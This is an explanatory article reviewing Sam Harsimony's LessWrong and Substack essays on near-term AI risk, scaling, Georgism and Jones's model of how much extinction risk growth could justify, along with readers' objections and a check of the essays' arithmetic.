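# Sam Harsimony's essays on LessWrong and how readers answered them

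## Who Harsimony is and what was posted on LessWrong

Sam Harsimony writes Splitting Infinity, a free Substack newsletter about technology, economics and the long-term future. Since 2021 Harsimony has also posted on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, under the name harsimony. Three essays show the range of topics. In *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* (2022), Harsimony expected AI to pose no threat to human survival for the next 10 to 20 years. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024) works out how much risk of extinction a society might accept in exchange for faster growth and longer lives. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* lists many inventions, including fusion power and orbital data centers, that Harsimony expects to lose out to cheaper rivals.

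### LessWrong and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after years of warning that a machine much smarter than people could be fatal to them. The site became the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately, often by assigning probabilities to their beliefs.

That history largely explains why so much of the writing on LessWrong concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It also explains the interest in timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI of a given power will arrive. Someone who expects dangerous AI in five years will want measures that work fast, while someone who expects it in forty has time for slow basic research. So for these readers, an essay arguing that the next decade or two are fairly safe is partly an argument about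 what to work on. Harsimony made the link explicit in the title of another post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want).

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, can be negative. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so a score of 57 does not mean that 57 people approved. Comments have a separate score for agreement, but posts don't, so a reader who thinks an essay is wrong but worth reading has to say so in a comment.

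### From WordPress to Substack

Harsimony began with a blog on WordPress. In an early version of the LessWrong profile, Harsimony claimed to be "a longtime LessWrong and SSC reader" who had finally started a blog and wanted feedback. (SSC is Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that shares many readers with LessWrong.) The blog is slightly older than the LessWrong posts. *Is Immortality Ethical?* went up on WordPress on 27 November 2020, and later entries covered the case for reducing people's need for sleep, the economist Robin Hanson's lesser-known ideas, and a model of how a charitable funder should spread its money over risky projects.

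Harsimony moved from WordPress to Substack sometime between two LessWrong posts. *Georgism in Space*, posted on 28 September 2022, linked to the WordPress blog (Harsimony, 2022), while the essay on Jones's model, posted on 4 March 2024, linked to the Substack, Splitting Infinity. Harsimony's LessWrong profile still listed the WordPress address in April 2024.

LessWrong labels both of these essays "linkpost", which means that the author published them elsewhere and then posted them again on the forum. Only some of Harsimony's posts are linkposts, and fewer come from the newsletter Splitting Infinity. Four clearly match essays in the newsletter: the one on Jones's model, *The economics of space tethers*, *On AI Scaling* and *Tech I'm skeptical of and why*. The best-known AI post, the optimistic one from May 2022, has no outside link and seems to have been written for LessWrong. *Massive Scaling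 Should be Frowned Upon* asks AI researchers to discourage the building of ever larger models. Harsimony posted it on LessWrong first and then copied it to the EA Forum, a sister site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

The newsletter covers a much wider range of topics than Harsimony's LessWrong posts. Reletter's *Splitting Infinity*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, gives its motto as "Roadmapping a better future for everything" and lists 60 weekly issues. Harsimony has written in the newsletter about running an economy on solar power and batteries, breaking waste down into reusable chemicals with very hot, pressurized water, designing cities for self-driving cars, and building a glass space habitat in low orbit. Another essay discusses the end of semiconductors and what might replace them. At least one LessWrong reader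 mentioned that essay in a comment, but the forum's lists of Harsimony's posts do not include it. Those lists stop at *On AI Scaling*, so the essay may have been cross-posted later.

### The posts

The table lists the dated posts in date order, then the undated ones. The last column gives a post's rank by score among Harsimony's posts in April 2024, which helps somewhat where the score is missing. A blank cell means the value is unconfirmed.

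| Title | Date on LessWrong | Origin | Karma | Comments | Rank by score, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Goo Requires AI | 2021 | | | | 8 |
| Is Immortality Ethical? | 2021 | WordPress | | | |
| A Formula for the Value of Existential Risk Reduction | 2021 | | | | |
| Three Paths to Existential Risk from AI | 2021 | | | | |
| Counterfactual Contracts | 2021 | | | | 6 |
| Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk | 15 May 2022 | LessWrong | 57 | 27 | 1 |
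| Georgism in Space | 28 September 2022 | WordPress | 42 | 12 | 2 |
| Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model | 4 March 2024 | Substack | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Current AI Models Seem Sufficient for Low-Risk, Beneficial AI | | | | | 3 |
| Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy | | | | | 4 |
| AI Will Multiply | | | | | 5 |
| Cryosleep | | | | | 7 |
| Bootstrapping Language Models | | | | | 9 |
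| If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term | | | | | 10 |
| Massive Scaling Should be Frowned Upon | | LessWrong | | | |
| Some Thoughts On Using Auctions For Land Valuation | | | | | |
| The economics of space tethers | | Substack | | | |
| On AI Scaling | | Substack | | | |
| Tech I'm skeptical of and why | | Substack | | | |

Four of the five highest-ranked posts in April 2024 were about AI, and the other was about property rights in orbit. The ranking doesn't cover the tether essay, *On AI Scaling* or the list of doubtful technologies, which all came later.

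### Immortality, bargains and land

Several of the posts have little or nothing to do with AI forecasts, but they show habits of argument that recur in the rest. One example is *Is Immortality Ethical?*, whose argument Harsimony summarized on the EA Forum (*All of harsimony's Comments + Replies*). If limited resources have stopped the population from growing, each extra century of life for an existing person uses resources that could have supported a new person, so extending life may be wrong. The population has not reached that point, so the argument gives no reason to stop research on ageing today.

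One LessWrong reader asked whether this was any different from an ordinary question about allocating resources. Harsimony answered that it was mostly the same for anyone willing to trade the welfare of existing people against the welfare of people who might exist, but that many people instinctively refuse the trade. This seems right, and it shows where the argument is weak, since someone who thinks that merely possible people have no claim on us can reject the conclusion straight away. Harsimony admitted sidestepping the ethical premises and described the essay as a brainteaser for drawing out intuitions.

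*Counterfactual Contracts* is about bargains that the other side would have accepted if someone could have asked. In a later comment, Harsimony applied the idea to AI and suggested that people could commit in advance to terms they expect a superintelligent AI to accept, such as rights and a promise to preserve it, and only then build it, carefully. People would have to predict what the AI would accept and, because the commitment wouldn't bind it, rely on it to keep its side.

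The posts on land start from Georgism, the doctrine of the nineteenth-century economist Henry George that governments should tax the value of land, not buildings or labor. That value is hard to measure because land usually sells together with whatever is built on it. In *Some Thoughts On Using Auctions For Land Valuation*, Harsimony proposed using auction bids to measure it. An owner who wants to sell holds an auction, and the winning bid for the land sets the new owner's tax, which then changes at a rate known in advance. If the rate is zero, the owner pays the same amount every year and can plan around it. A high rate leads owners to auction land more often, so that it goes to whoever values it most. Harsimony thought a high rate would be bad for homes but might be useful for something like broadband spectrum.

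After a reader doubted the numbers, Harsimony reran the calculation with the reader's figures, a $100,000 plot under a $400,000 building. The buyer paid about $233,000 for the building and bid $126,000 for the land, a total of $359,000 for property worth $500,000. The bid exceeds the land's true value because bidders who expect to get the building cheaply add part of the saving to their offer for the land. A tax on the bid therefore falls partly on the building, which Georgists want to avoid. Harsimony conceded that this was a big problem in that case but disputed the example, saying that the median American property gets about half its value from the land and that the share can pass 70% in city centers. That's a fair defense of the scheme for cities, but the flaw remains wherever land is cheap.

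*Georgism in Space* applied the same doctrine to orbits, where a plot of "land" moves. Harsimony suggested "some sort of ownership of space-time", with an owner holding a location now and at all future times. A reader called philh replied that this seemed to require solving the n-body problem, which means predicting how many objects move when each pulls on all the others. No general exact formula exists, and small errors grow. Computers can still predict most orbits well enough for years ahead, so I expect the objection to rule out a perpetual title but matter much less for a lease of limited length.

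### How far to trust the scores

Harsimony's highest-scoring post of the WordPress years appeared at the end of a busy week. Three days earlier, the laboratory DeepMind had presented Gato, a single AI model trained to do many different tasks, and LessWrong was full of discussion about it. Of the fifty posts that appeared between the afternoon of 10 May 2022 and the end of 15 May, Harsimony's ranked twelfth by karma and ninth by number of comments. That is a decent result for an essay that went against the prevailing mood on the site, though its karma was well below the 277 of the week's top post, which was about whether anyone can predict AI progress.

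Other posts from the same week are a reason not to read too much into karma or comment counts. One, on correcting miscalibrated shame, ended at −31 karma with 34 comments, more than Harsimony got. Another, an hour-long read on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), reached 58 karma with no comments. Many comments may mean that an essay is good, or that it is wrong in a way people enjoy correcting. Under *Tech I'm skeptical of and why*, a reader who works in quantum computing argued about trains but didn't dispute Harsimony's doubts about quantum computing.

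*Georgism in Space* has 42 karma, so a fair number of people evidently liked it, but only two readers commented. Of its 12 comments, six are by M. Y. Zuo, one is by philh, and the other five are Harsimony's own. None scored above 3.

The response to the essay on Jones's model, 7 karma and no comments, is even harder to interpret. The essay is a series of integrals on a question LessWrong readers care about a great deal. I guess few of them worked through the algebra, though perhaps they did and had nothing to add. Either way, the lack of comments isn't evidence that the derivation is right.

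Some of the sharper responses to Harsimony's ideas are not on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, Harsimony suggested a safeguard for schemes that pay charitable projects once their results are known. Such schemes reward success but leave the people behind a harmful project no worse off, so Harsimony wanted each project to post collateral, which the funder could destroy if the project did harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt found this interesting if hacky, and asked how it would work when nobody knows in advance who the funders will be. A user named Emrik thought the safeguard would not survive competition, since a rival exchange could drop the collateral requirement and take the business. LessWrong scores don't reflect this discussion or any comments subscribers left under the essays on Substack.

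## Why Harsimony thought near-term AI risk was low

One of Harsimony's earliest arguments about AI appeared in *Grey Goo Requires AI* (2021). Grey goo is an imagined disaster in which tiny self-replicating machines turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves. Harsimony argued that such machines could threaten human survival only if they were intelligent.

A replicator needs energy, a way to move, tools for finding and refining materials, a workshop for making parts, a copy of its own blueprint and some way of deciding what to do. Copying is risky because any error that makes a machine multiply faster will spread. Harsimony imagined a machine with instructions to go one kilometer west, build a copy and repeat. If a cosmic ray deletes the "k" in "km", the machine's descendants travel only one meter before copying themselves. These machines are a nuisance, but they're stupid, and anyone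 can pick one up and scrap it. They become a threat to humanity only if they evolve intelligence, and Harsimony thought that any solution to AI alignment would also solve that problem.

Readers replied that replicators could be dangerous enough without intelligence. One described an altered bacterium that lives on carbon dioxide and water and needs no onboard AI. Another imagined an airborne mold that uses up the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and freezes the planet. Harsimony granted that nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe and narrowed the claim to existential risk, arguing that replicators would have to outsmart humanity to wipe it out. This doesn't really address the mold example, since the mold would succeed by spreading quickly and widely. As one commenter noted, a computer virus isn't intelligent either, though its designer may be. Harsimony eventually agreed that people should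 prepare shelters and defensive replicators, but still gave AI priority because dangerous AI would probably arrive sooner.

In *Satisf-AI*, a post earlier than the optimistic one of May 2022, Harsimony proposed that people could try to reduce the danger from AI by getting by with less intelligent systems. Harsimony thought simple, narrow systems could supply most of the inventions and labor that people want from a superintelligence, but its decisions would be harder to replace. The essayist Gwern had argued that any AI tool tends to become an agent, a system that acts with little supervision, because removing people from the process saves money. Harsimony accepted that but still expected many tools to stay simple, since nobody will pay for vastly more computation to get slightly better movie recommendations.

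### The forecast of May 2022

In *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, Harsimony turned this hope into a prediction. Harsimony expected foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, to keep improving for a while through more data, better training and specialized chips. Harsimony also expected companies to run short of data eventually, but to start preferring smaller, faster models that are easier to audit before then. They would distill their large models into specialists by training smaller models on the large models' outputs.

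Harsimony expected industries to adopt these specialists slowly, because they do most things slowly. The specialists would gain autonomy over time but remain tool AI, which performs set tasks for people and doesn't pursue goals of its own. Harsimony accepted that they might eventually be dangerous, but couldn't see "this path leading to high existential risk" within a decade or so.

Harsimony's argument depends mostly on AI systems being specialized. If the most capable systems stay general and companies keep improving them, slow adoption of narrow tools by hospitals or banks does little to reduce the risk. Data shortages would reduce it only if they stopped general models from improving before they became dangerous, and Harsimony didn't estimate when that would be.

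Harsimony advised most of the AI safety field to plan over 10 to 20 years. People should feel safe investing in infrastructure and building a movement, and newcomers should assume that they had time to make a difference. A few researchers should still act as if time were very short and "roll the dice" on ideas that might pay off quickly. On the EA Forum, Harsimony separately argued that people should keep working on alignment whatever their forecast, even if they were pessimists who thought the work couldn't help or optimists who thought it wasn't necessary, because doing too much of it would be a far smaller mistake than doing too little and causing a catastrophe.

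### What readers disputed

The first critic in the thread objected that many competent AI services could together cause a catastrophe without any single scheming agent. The critic also argued that useful tools wouldn't stop laboratories from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, because several laboratories were openly trying to build it and had the money. Harsimony mostly agreed with both points and disputed only the timing.

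That is a large concession, because the original argument was that companies would have little reason to build dangerous systems soon. If they'll build them anyway, the forecast depends on how hard AGI is, and Harsimony had said little about that. In Harsimony's defense, another commenter argued that a laboratory might spend $100 million on AGI for the prestige, but would be less likely to spend $1 billion if models costing $100 million had failed to make money.

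A longer comment addressed the timing. Its writer found the story about harmless specialists plausible but thought the conclusion was probably wrong, because one incautious laboratory is enough to cause a disaster. For the next decade to be safe, every laboratory has to refrain from building dangerous AGI or fail at it, including laboratories that don't exist yet and may use techniques nobody has invented. If each of 20 laboratories independently had a 98% chance of causing no disaster, the chance of no disaster at all would be about 67%. Real laboratories aren't independent, since they copy one another and face the same technical obstacles, so the true figure could be much higher. Harsimony didn't reply.

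Others doubted that anyone could tell in advance what a model would be able to do. One commenter pointed out that larger models kept gaining abilities that the usual trends didn't predict, and that new ways of prompting added more. For example, asking Google's PaLM model to reason in steps had greatly improved its results. The commenter also noted that DeepMind's Gato was only a predictive model but acted like an agent, because its designers had treated its outputs as actions and fed the results back in. So whether a model is a tool or an agent might depend on what somebody connects it to.

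Someone else explained why general models might win commercially. Nobody can train a good chatbot on one page of text, but a company can use that page to adapt GPT-3, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. Whoever has the most computing power will therefore make their model as general as they can.

The advice held up better than the forecast. A commenter who thought dangerous AI might well come soon pointed out that people should also consider how much good each plan would do under each timeline. If AGI arrives in three years, perhaps nothing a newcomer does will matter, so a ten-year plan can be the best choice even for someone who thinks three years is quite likely.

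### The argument over what researchers believed

Harsimony also wrote that most people in AI safety would probably agree, and that recent pessimistic posts didn't represent the field. These claims started the longest exchange in the thread. One commenter put existential risk in the next decade or so at perhaps 50% or more, complained that "high" could mean 10% or 50%, and asked for a survey.

Two other commenters compared their estimates of existential risk if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives within ten years. One said about 25% and the other about 20%. The second agreed with Harsimony because they expected such AI to take longer. The risk from such AI over the decade is the estimate multiplied by the chance that it arrives in that time. Someone who accepted the 20% estimate and gave such AI a 30% chance of arriving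 within the decade would put the risk at 6%.

One participant linked to a survey, apparently *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). Its organizer wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. Their median estimates were 20% for an existential catastrophe from too little technical safety research and 30% for one from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The questions had no ten-year limit, so the answers couldn't settle the argument.

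Two commenters then bet $100 at even odds on a future survey. One wins if fewer than half the respondents give more than a 10% chance to an AI takeover, or a similar irreversible loss of human control, by 2032. Neither had to run the survey, and they set no deadline for it. The commenter who took the gloomier side admitted having "very little idea what the community thinks" and said they had wanted to challenge a consensus that Harsimony had asserted without evidence.

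A third commenter wanted to bet on the end of the world itself. Nobody can collect on such a bet afterward, so the optimist usually pays first. The commenter asked for $1,000 immediately and offered to return it with an extra $100 at the end of 2032 if humanity was still around. A reader replied that the return was about 1% a year, worse than Treasury bonds even for someone certain to win. The commenter raised the offer to $2,985, but the reader had already said that a ten-year bet with a stranger was too much trouble.

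The $100 bet still seems to be open. The closest thing to the survey needed to settle it is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports answers from 59 people in February 2026. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, but the deadline was 2100. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Interpolating between those dates gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, and multiplying that by the 25% risk of disaster gives 10%, which is the bet's threshold. This estimate is crude because it combines medians from different questions and assumes that disaster follows AGI at once, but even odds on the bet look about right.

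The sample is also a problem. One reader objected that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing certain ideas, told them to read memos by prominent members of the group, and then polled them. The reader guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Definitions of "doom" vary too. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some insiders who give odds of it mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks doom is almost certain.

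### Making do with current models

In *Current AI Models Seem Sufficient for Low-Risk, Beneficial AI*, Harsimony went further and argued that people should encourage careful use of existing models. A ChatGPT query cost about seven times as much as a Google search, but Harsimony thought companies could cut the cost of running a model tenfold, and that existing models could then make media, improve search and tutor children without much more scaling. Harsimony considered several dangers, including misinformation, help for criminals and models that rewrite themselves to become smarter, but expected the benefits to be far larger.

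In the post, Harsimony also leaned toward thinking that success with small models would satisfy companies and draw them away from large ones. Harsimony was unsure, since that success might instead attract money for larger and riskier models.

One commenter thought these models were safe for the time being because they lacked continuity, meaning they couldn't build on the previous day's work. A language model of the time could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, then started again with no memory, often as a different character. The commenter thought models already had enough intelligence and information to become agents. Longer context would provide some of the missing continuity, and so would regular retraining on material that the model's own characters had prepared. If this is right, companies could make an existing model more dangerous without making it larger,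 which undercuts the idea of stopping at a safe size.

### Data as the only bottleneck

Harsimony returned to the subject in *On AI Scaling* (2025), after avoiding it "mostly because everyone is talking about it". The essay is about how far AI can improve and hardly mentions risk. It begins with the Chinchilla scaling law, an equation for how well a language model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

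L is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches E, which is 1.82 in the version Harsimony used.

Harsimony interpreted E as the randomness of the text itself, the part that no model could predict, and tentatively put it at 1.82 bits per token. The law uses natural logarithms, so the figure should be about 2.6 bits, but this doesn't affect the rest of the essay.

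Harsimony argued that a model can therefore only be as good as its data. A model that learns from the moves of chess players rated 2000 will approach that rating. This is a little too strict. If those players blunder in different positions, a model that always picks the most common move will avoid many of their mistakes and play better than they do. Harsimony allowed for temporary gains of this kind in a footnote, but expected further training to bring the rating back to 2000.

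Most of the essay deals with apparent exceptions. A model that trains on its own writing gains little, because "perpetual motion machines are not allowed in statistics". When people pick out the best of that writing, they add information, so Harsimony counted their choices as new data. Self-play is the main exception. Where a computer can check the result, as in chess, code or mathematical proof, a model can produce its own noise-free training data, and Harsimony saw "no limit to what the model can learn". Progress would still slow down, since a very strong chess program makes few mistakes to learn from, but nobody knew when the slowdown would become significant.

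Harsimony concluded that the size and quality of the dataset are the only bottleneck. Beren (2026) argues in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* that natural data contain ever rarer features and that each increase in scale lets a model learn a few more of them, which is a reason to believe most of Harsimony's conclusion. But Beren adds that this pattern shows up fully only with a good architecture, so the dataset is not the only bottleneck.

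Harsimony estimated that the Library of Congress and a century of research papers hold at most 18.2 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the training data for Meta's Llama 3. Repeating data might stretch the supply fivefold, and synthetic text might do so again. Combining both sources and both increases gives about 830 trillion tokens, ignoring any overlap. A commenter projected that a $150 billion training system in 2028 would use about 2,500 trillion, by repeating 80 trillion tokens some 30 times. On those figures, training data would run short by 2028. In the Substack version of *On AI Scaling*, Harsimony later added that Meta had apparently trained on a pirate library of 4.6 million books, only 3.5% of all those ever published.

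The same commenter corrected Harsimony on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Chinchilla's figure was 20 tokens per parameter, but for Llama 3 it was 37, and for models that use only a small part of their network at a time it could exceed 200. Harsimony welcomed the numbers and admitted being unsure which way the trend ran. The essay describes parameters as a constant or falling share of the data, but in the reply Harsimony took the same fit to show the opposite.

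The role of data in Harsimony's argument changed between 2022 and 2025, although Harsimony announced no change of view and wrote only "I mostly said my piece back then". In 2022, a shortage of data was one reason to expect general models to stall. By 2025, Harsimony expected companies to get around the shortage with self-play, robots and "an army of philosophers", and thought that bootstrapping in domains where answers can be checked could be enough for almost anything. These later views give less reason to think near-term risk is low.

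### The forecasts against AI in late 2026

The prediction about specialists has failed so far. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are general models that work as agents, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies sell narrow products, but many of these are general models with instructions and tools attached, much as the comment about GPT-3 suggested.

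Harsimony's guess about money looks wrong too. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach puts new commitments by the big cloud companies at $500 billion and the industry's total at more than $1 trillion. Dubach is an investor writing on a personal blog, so the totals are rough, and they cover equipment for the whole industry, not one project. Still, they are far above the $1 billion threshold discussed in the thread. The commenter had doubted that a laboratory would spend that much only if cheaper models failed commercially, but those models succeeded and spending then grew.

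Harsimony was more accurate about model size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies testing training recipes at length before committing to a huge run. Grok 4 had trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Lockwood (2026), who spent a year supporting the training of a massive model at Microsoft, concludes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that such models weren't worth the trouble, partly because the work relied on newly made chips. Dubach cites a paper by the AI researcher Sara Hooker in which Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon, with 180 billion.

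Smaller models haven't proved safer, though. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel, like Harsimony, wants researchers to concentrate on shrinking models that are already good enough. But Raffel also describes an AI worm, a program that spreads between computers, apparently built from a mediocre model and sophisticated surrounding software. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the best model of May 2022 now takes about a hundredth of the computation. That helps anyone who wants cheap tools, but it also strengthens the objection about one careless laboratory, because many more laboratories can afford to build such a model.

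None of this refutes the main forecast, which was about catastrophe and runs to 2032. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for it. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, someone who put it at 50% would have expected a 73% chance of no catastrophe by now, against 98% for someone who put it at 5%. Most pessimists also expect the danger to grow as AI improves, which makes four and a half years without a catastrophe even weaker evidence. As for the advice, a ten-year project that began in 2022 would finish about a year before the AI safety leaders' median date for AGI, and a twenty-year project would finish nine years after it.

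## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

In 2022, Harsimony thought the near-term risk from AI was low. In March 2024, Harsimony considered how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable, using a model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it or makes them much richer, and worked out the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble is still worth taking.

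### Jones's model

The model starts from the value of a year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. He also assumes that extra consumption adds less and less to a person's welfare, up to a ceiling. In his middle case, with death worth 0 and today's average consumption set to 1, a year of life at consumption c is worth

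u(c) = 7 − 1/c

So an average person today gets 6 units a year, and an infinitely rich person gets only 7.

A social planner adds up these units for everyone alive at each date, with future welfare counting for less at a yearly discount rate ρ. If the population grows at rate n and consumption per person at rate g, total welfare for each person alive today is

W = 7/(ρ − n) − 1/(ρ − n + g)

This only works if ρ is larger than n. Otherwise the population grows at least as fast as the discount shrinks each person's weight, and the total is infinite.

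Since extinction has a value of zero, AI is worth developing if W with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, exceeds W without AI. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus the ratio of W without AI to W with AI.

Jones assumes that ρ − n is 2% today and that consumption grows 2% a year, which makes W equal to 325. An AI that raises growth to 10% brings W to about 342, enough to justify a 4.9% chance of extinction. Infinite growth raises W only to 350, which justifies a 7.1% risk. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the population grows half a percentage point faster and the acceptable risk rises to 29% with 10% growth or 30% with infinite growth. Longer lives add whole years of welfare, so the ceiling on welfare from consumption doesn't limit their value.

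The result depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a risk-aversion parameter, which is 2 in the formulas above. At 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling, so Jones finds that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Harsimony preferred values above 1 and said people's measured risk aversion is about 1.5. At that value, the highest acceptable risk under Jones's formula is 17% for infinite growth with no gain in lifespan, more than twice the figure in his middle case.

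### Letting AI raise population growth

Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. Harsimony thought this was silly, since an AI that could double lifespans could surely affect births too. The objection is stronger if AI leads to emulated human minds, or if AI systems count morally. Harsimony therefore replaced births minus deaths with a single population growth rate that AI could raise directly.

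Suppose AI brings infinite consumption growth and raises population growth from 1% to 2%. With a discount rate of 3%, the gap between the discount rate and population growth is 2% without AI, as in Jones, and 1% with it. Welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI, as before, and 7/0.01 = 700 with it. The required chance of survival is 325/700, or 46%, so the planner accepts a 54% risk of extinction. Harsimony's summary gives 52%, which is close enough that it probably uses similar inputs.

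The same summary gives 30% for the original model. Both versions use the same algebra, and the new figure is higher because it assumes a larger rise in population growth. The 30% matches Jones's case of a halved death rate, where population growth rises by half a point, while the 52% comes from a rise of a full point. If AI adds only half a point in Harsimony's version, the acceptable risk is also 30%.

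The essay also seems to contradict itself. Harsimony wrote that at 2% population growth the required chance of survival is "basically zero", yet an acceptable risk of 52% means the required chance is 48%. Different discount rates would explain the gap, but the essay doesn't give the rate behind either number. The table applies the formula at several discount rates, always with infinite consumption growth and a starting population growth of 1%.

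| Discount rate | Acceptable risk if population growth stays at 1% | Acceptable risk if it rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 4% | 8.6% | 39% |
| 3% | 7.1% | 54% |
| 2.5% | 6.1% | 69% |
| 2.1% | 5.1% | 91% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 100% |

At a discount rate of 2%, a population growing at 2% has infinite total welfare, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The statement about survival therefore fits a discount rate near 2%, while the summary fits one near 3%.

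The table also shows why a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk. Faster population growth makes little difference at first, but after a few centuries it means vastly more people. A planner with a lower discount rate gives those people more weight, and so accepts a higher risk of extinction to bring them into existence. If AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, because later generations would have been rich anyway through ordinary growth and would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Jones found both effects. When he lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite growth alone fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, but with a halved death rate it rose from 30% to 91%.

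Harsimony saw that this could lead to ruin if society faces the decision more than once. A society that accepts a 52% risk three times has about an 11% chance of surviving all three.

### Valuing extra people less

To make the planner more cautious, Harsimony replaced the size of the population with its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount of welfare. Harsimony compared this to the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers and investors that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. Someone who follows the rule never risks everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no gain can make up for that. In Harsimony's model, though, extinction is still worth zero rather than minus infinity, so the planner lacks this protection.

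The next step, setting the starting population to 1, causes a bigger problem. Harsimony did this to simplify the algebra, on the grounds that shifting or rescaling a utility function changes nothing. That is true if every outcome shifts together, but here the value of extinction stays at zero while the value of every other outcome changes. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so today's population is worth the same as extinction. If the population never grew, welfare without AI would be zero forever, and the planner would accept almost any risk to raise it.

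The acceptable risk also depends on the unit used to measure population. With a 3% discount rate and population growth rising from 1% to 2%, it is 53% if today's population counts as 1, 19% if the planner counts in billions, so that the population starts at 8, and 10% if the planner counts individual people. In Jones's version the unit doesn't matter, because the starting population cancels out.

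Harsimony reports an acceptable risk of 36% for the logarithmic version, but the printed formula can't produce that figure with a starting population of 1. The required chance of survival is then 1%/2%, or one half, times a factor slightly below 1, so the acceptable risk is above 50%. A different starting population could give 36%. Harsimony also thought this version preserved the tendency of patient societies to take more risk, but under the formula they accept slightly less. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% lowers the acceptable risk from 52.6% to 51.8%.

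In the last version, welfare from population has a ceiling, as welfare from consumption does. Harsimony found that, starting from today's population, the required chance of survival stays at 92% however fast the population grows, which is the source of the 8% figure. Welfare from eight billion people is already so close to the ceiling that more people add almost nothing, which leaves only the benefit of higher consumption. Valuing that benefit alone at a 3% discount rate gives an acceptable risk of 8.6%.

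This makes the fall from 36% to 8% hard to interpret. The logarithmic version also gives about 10% when the planner counts every person alive today, so much of the apparent caution may come from the starting population. It is also unclear where the ceiling should be. Jones can set his using evidence on what people pay to avoid a risk of death, but nobody has comparable evidence on how much value a ninth billion people would add to the world.

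In a footnote to the Substack version, Harsimony called it "weird" that the acceptable risk falls to zero as the curve for population approaches a logarithm. This probably happens because one term falls toward minus infinity while the constant meant to keep life better than extinction stays fixed. Jones avoids this by choosing a new constant each time he changes the curve.

Following Leopold Aschenbrenner's work on existential risk and growth, Harsimony also argued that the acceptable risk must fall exponentially over time for total risk to remain finite. A slower decline, such as one proportional to 1/t², would also keep it finite. Harsimony then suggested multiplying the required chance of survival by a factor that shrinks over time, but this would allow more risk each year. The factor should multiply the acceptable risk instead.

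### What readers made of it

Harsimony compared the four results with a chart of published estimates of the chance of doom, which had a median of 25%. At that level of risk, three of the four versions would justify going ahead with AI. Harsimony added in a footnote that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, could use this kind of argument "if e/accs were more reasonable".

The essay got no comments on LessWrong, but one reader left a long comment under the Substack version. The reader was surprised that a society would accept so much risk for such modest gains, but thought the analysis looked sound. It made the reader slightly more willing to accept AI risk for selfish reasons. The reader's overall view didn't change, because they put the chance of doom at about 60%, above even the most permissive cutoff. They also asked for an intuitive explanation of why lower discounting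 led to more risk. No reply from Harsimony appears below the comment.

The effect depends partly on which of Jones's models one uses. His paper opens with a simpler one, in which society chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. In his middle case, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. *Robust longterm comparisons* points out that the discount rate cancels out of this model, because all the gains and losses arrive at once.

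The Substack commenter also doubted that growth could be infinite. They expected very fast growth for a while, then a long slowdown as civilization spread through space at close to the speed of light, and eventually decline as usable energy ran out. They guessed that this wouldn't change the results much. That's right for consumption, since going from 10% growth to infinite growth raises the acceptable risk by only a percentage point or two in Jones's middle case. But limits on population growth matter far more. At a 2% discount rate, population growth of 2% forever justifies any risk short of certain extinction. If population growth instead drops back to 1% after a century, the acceptable risk is 52%.

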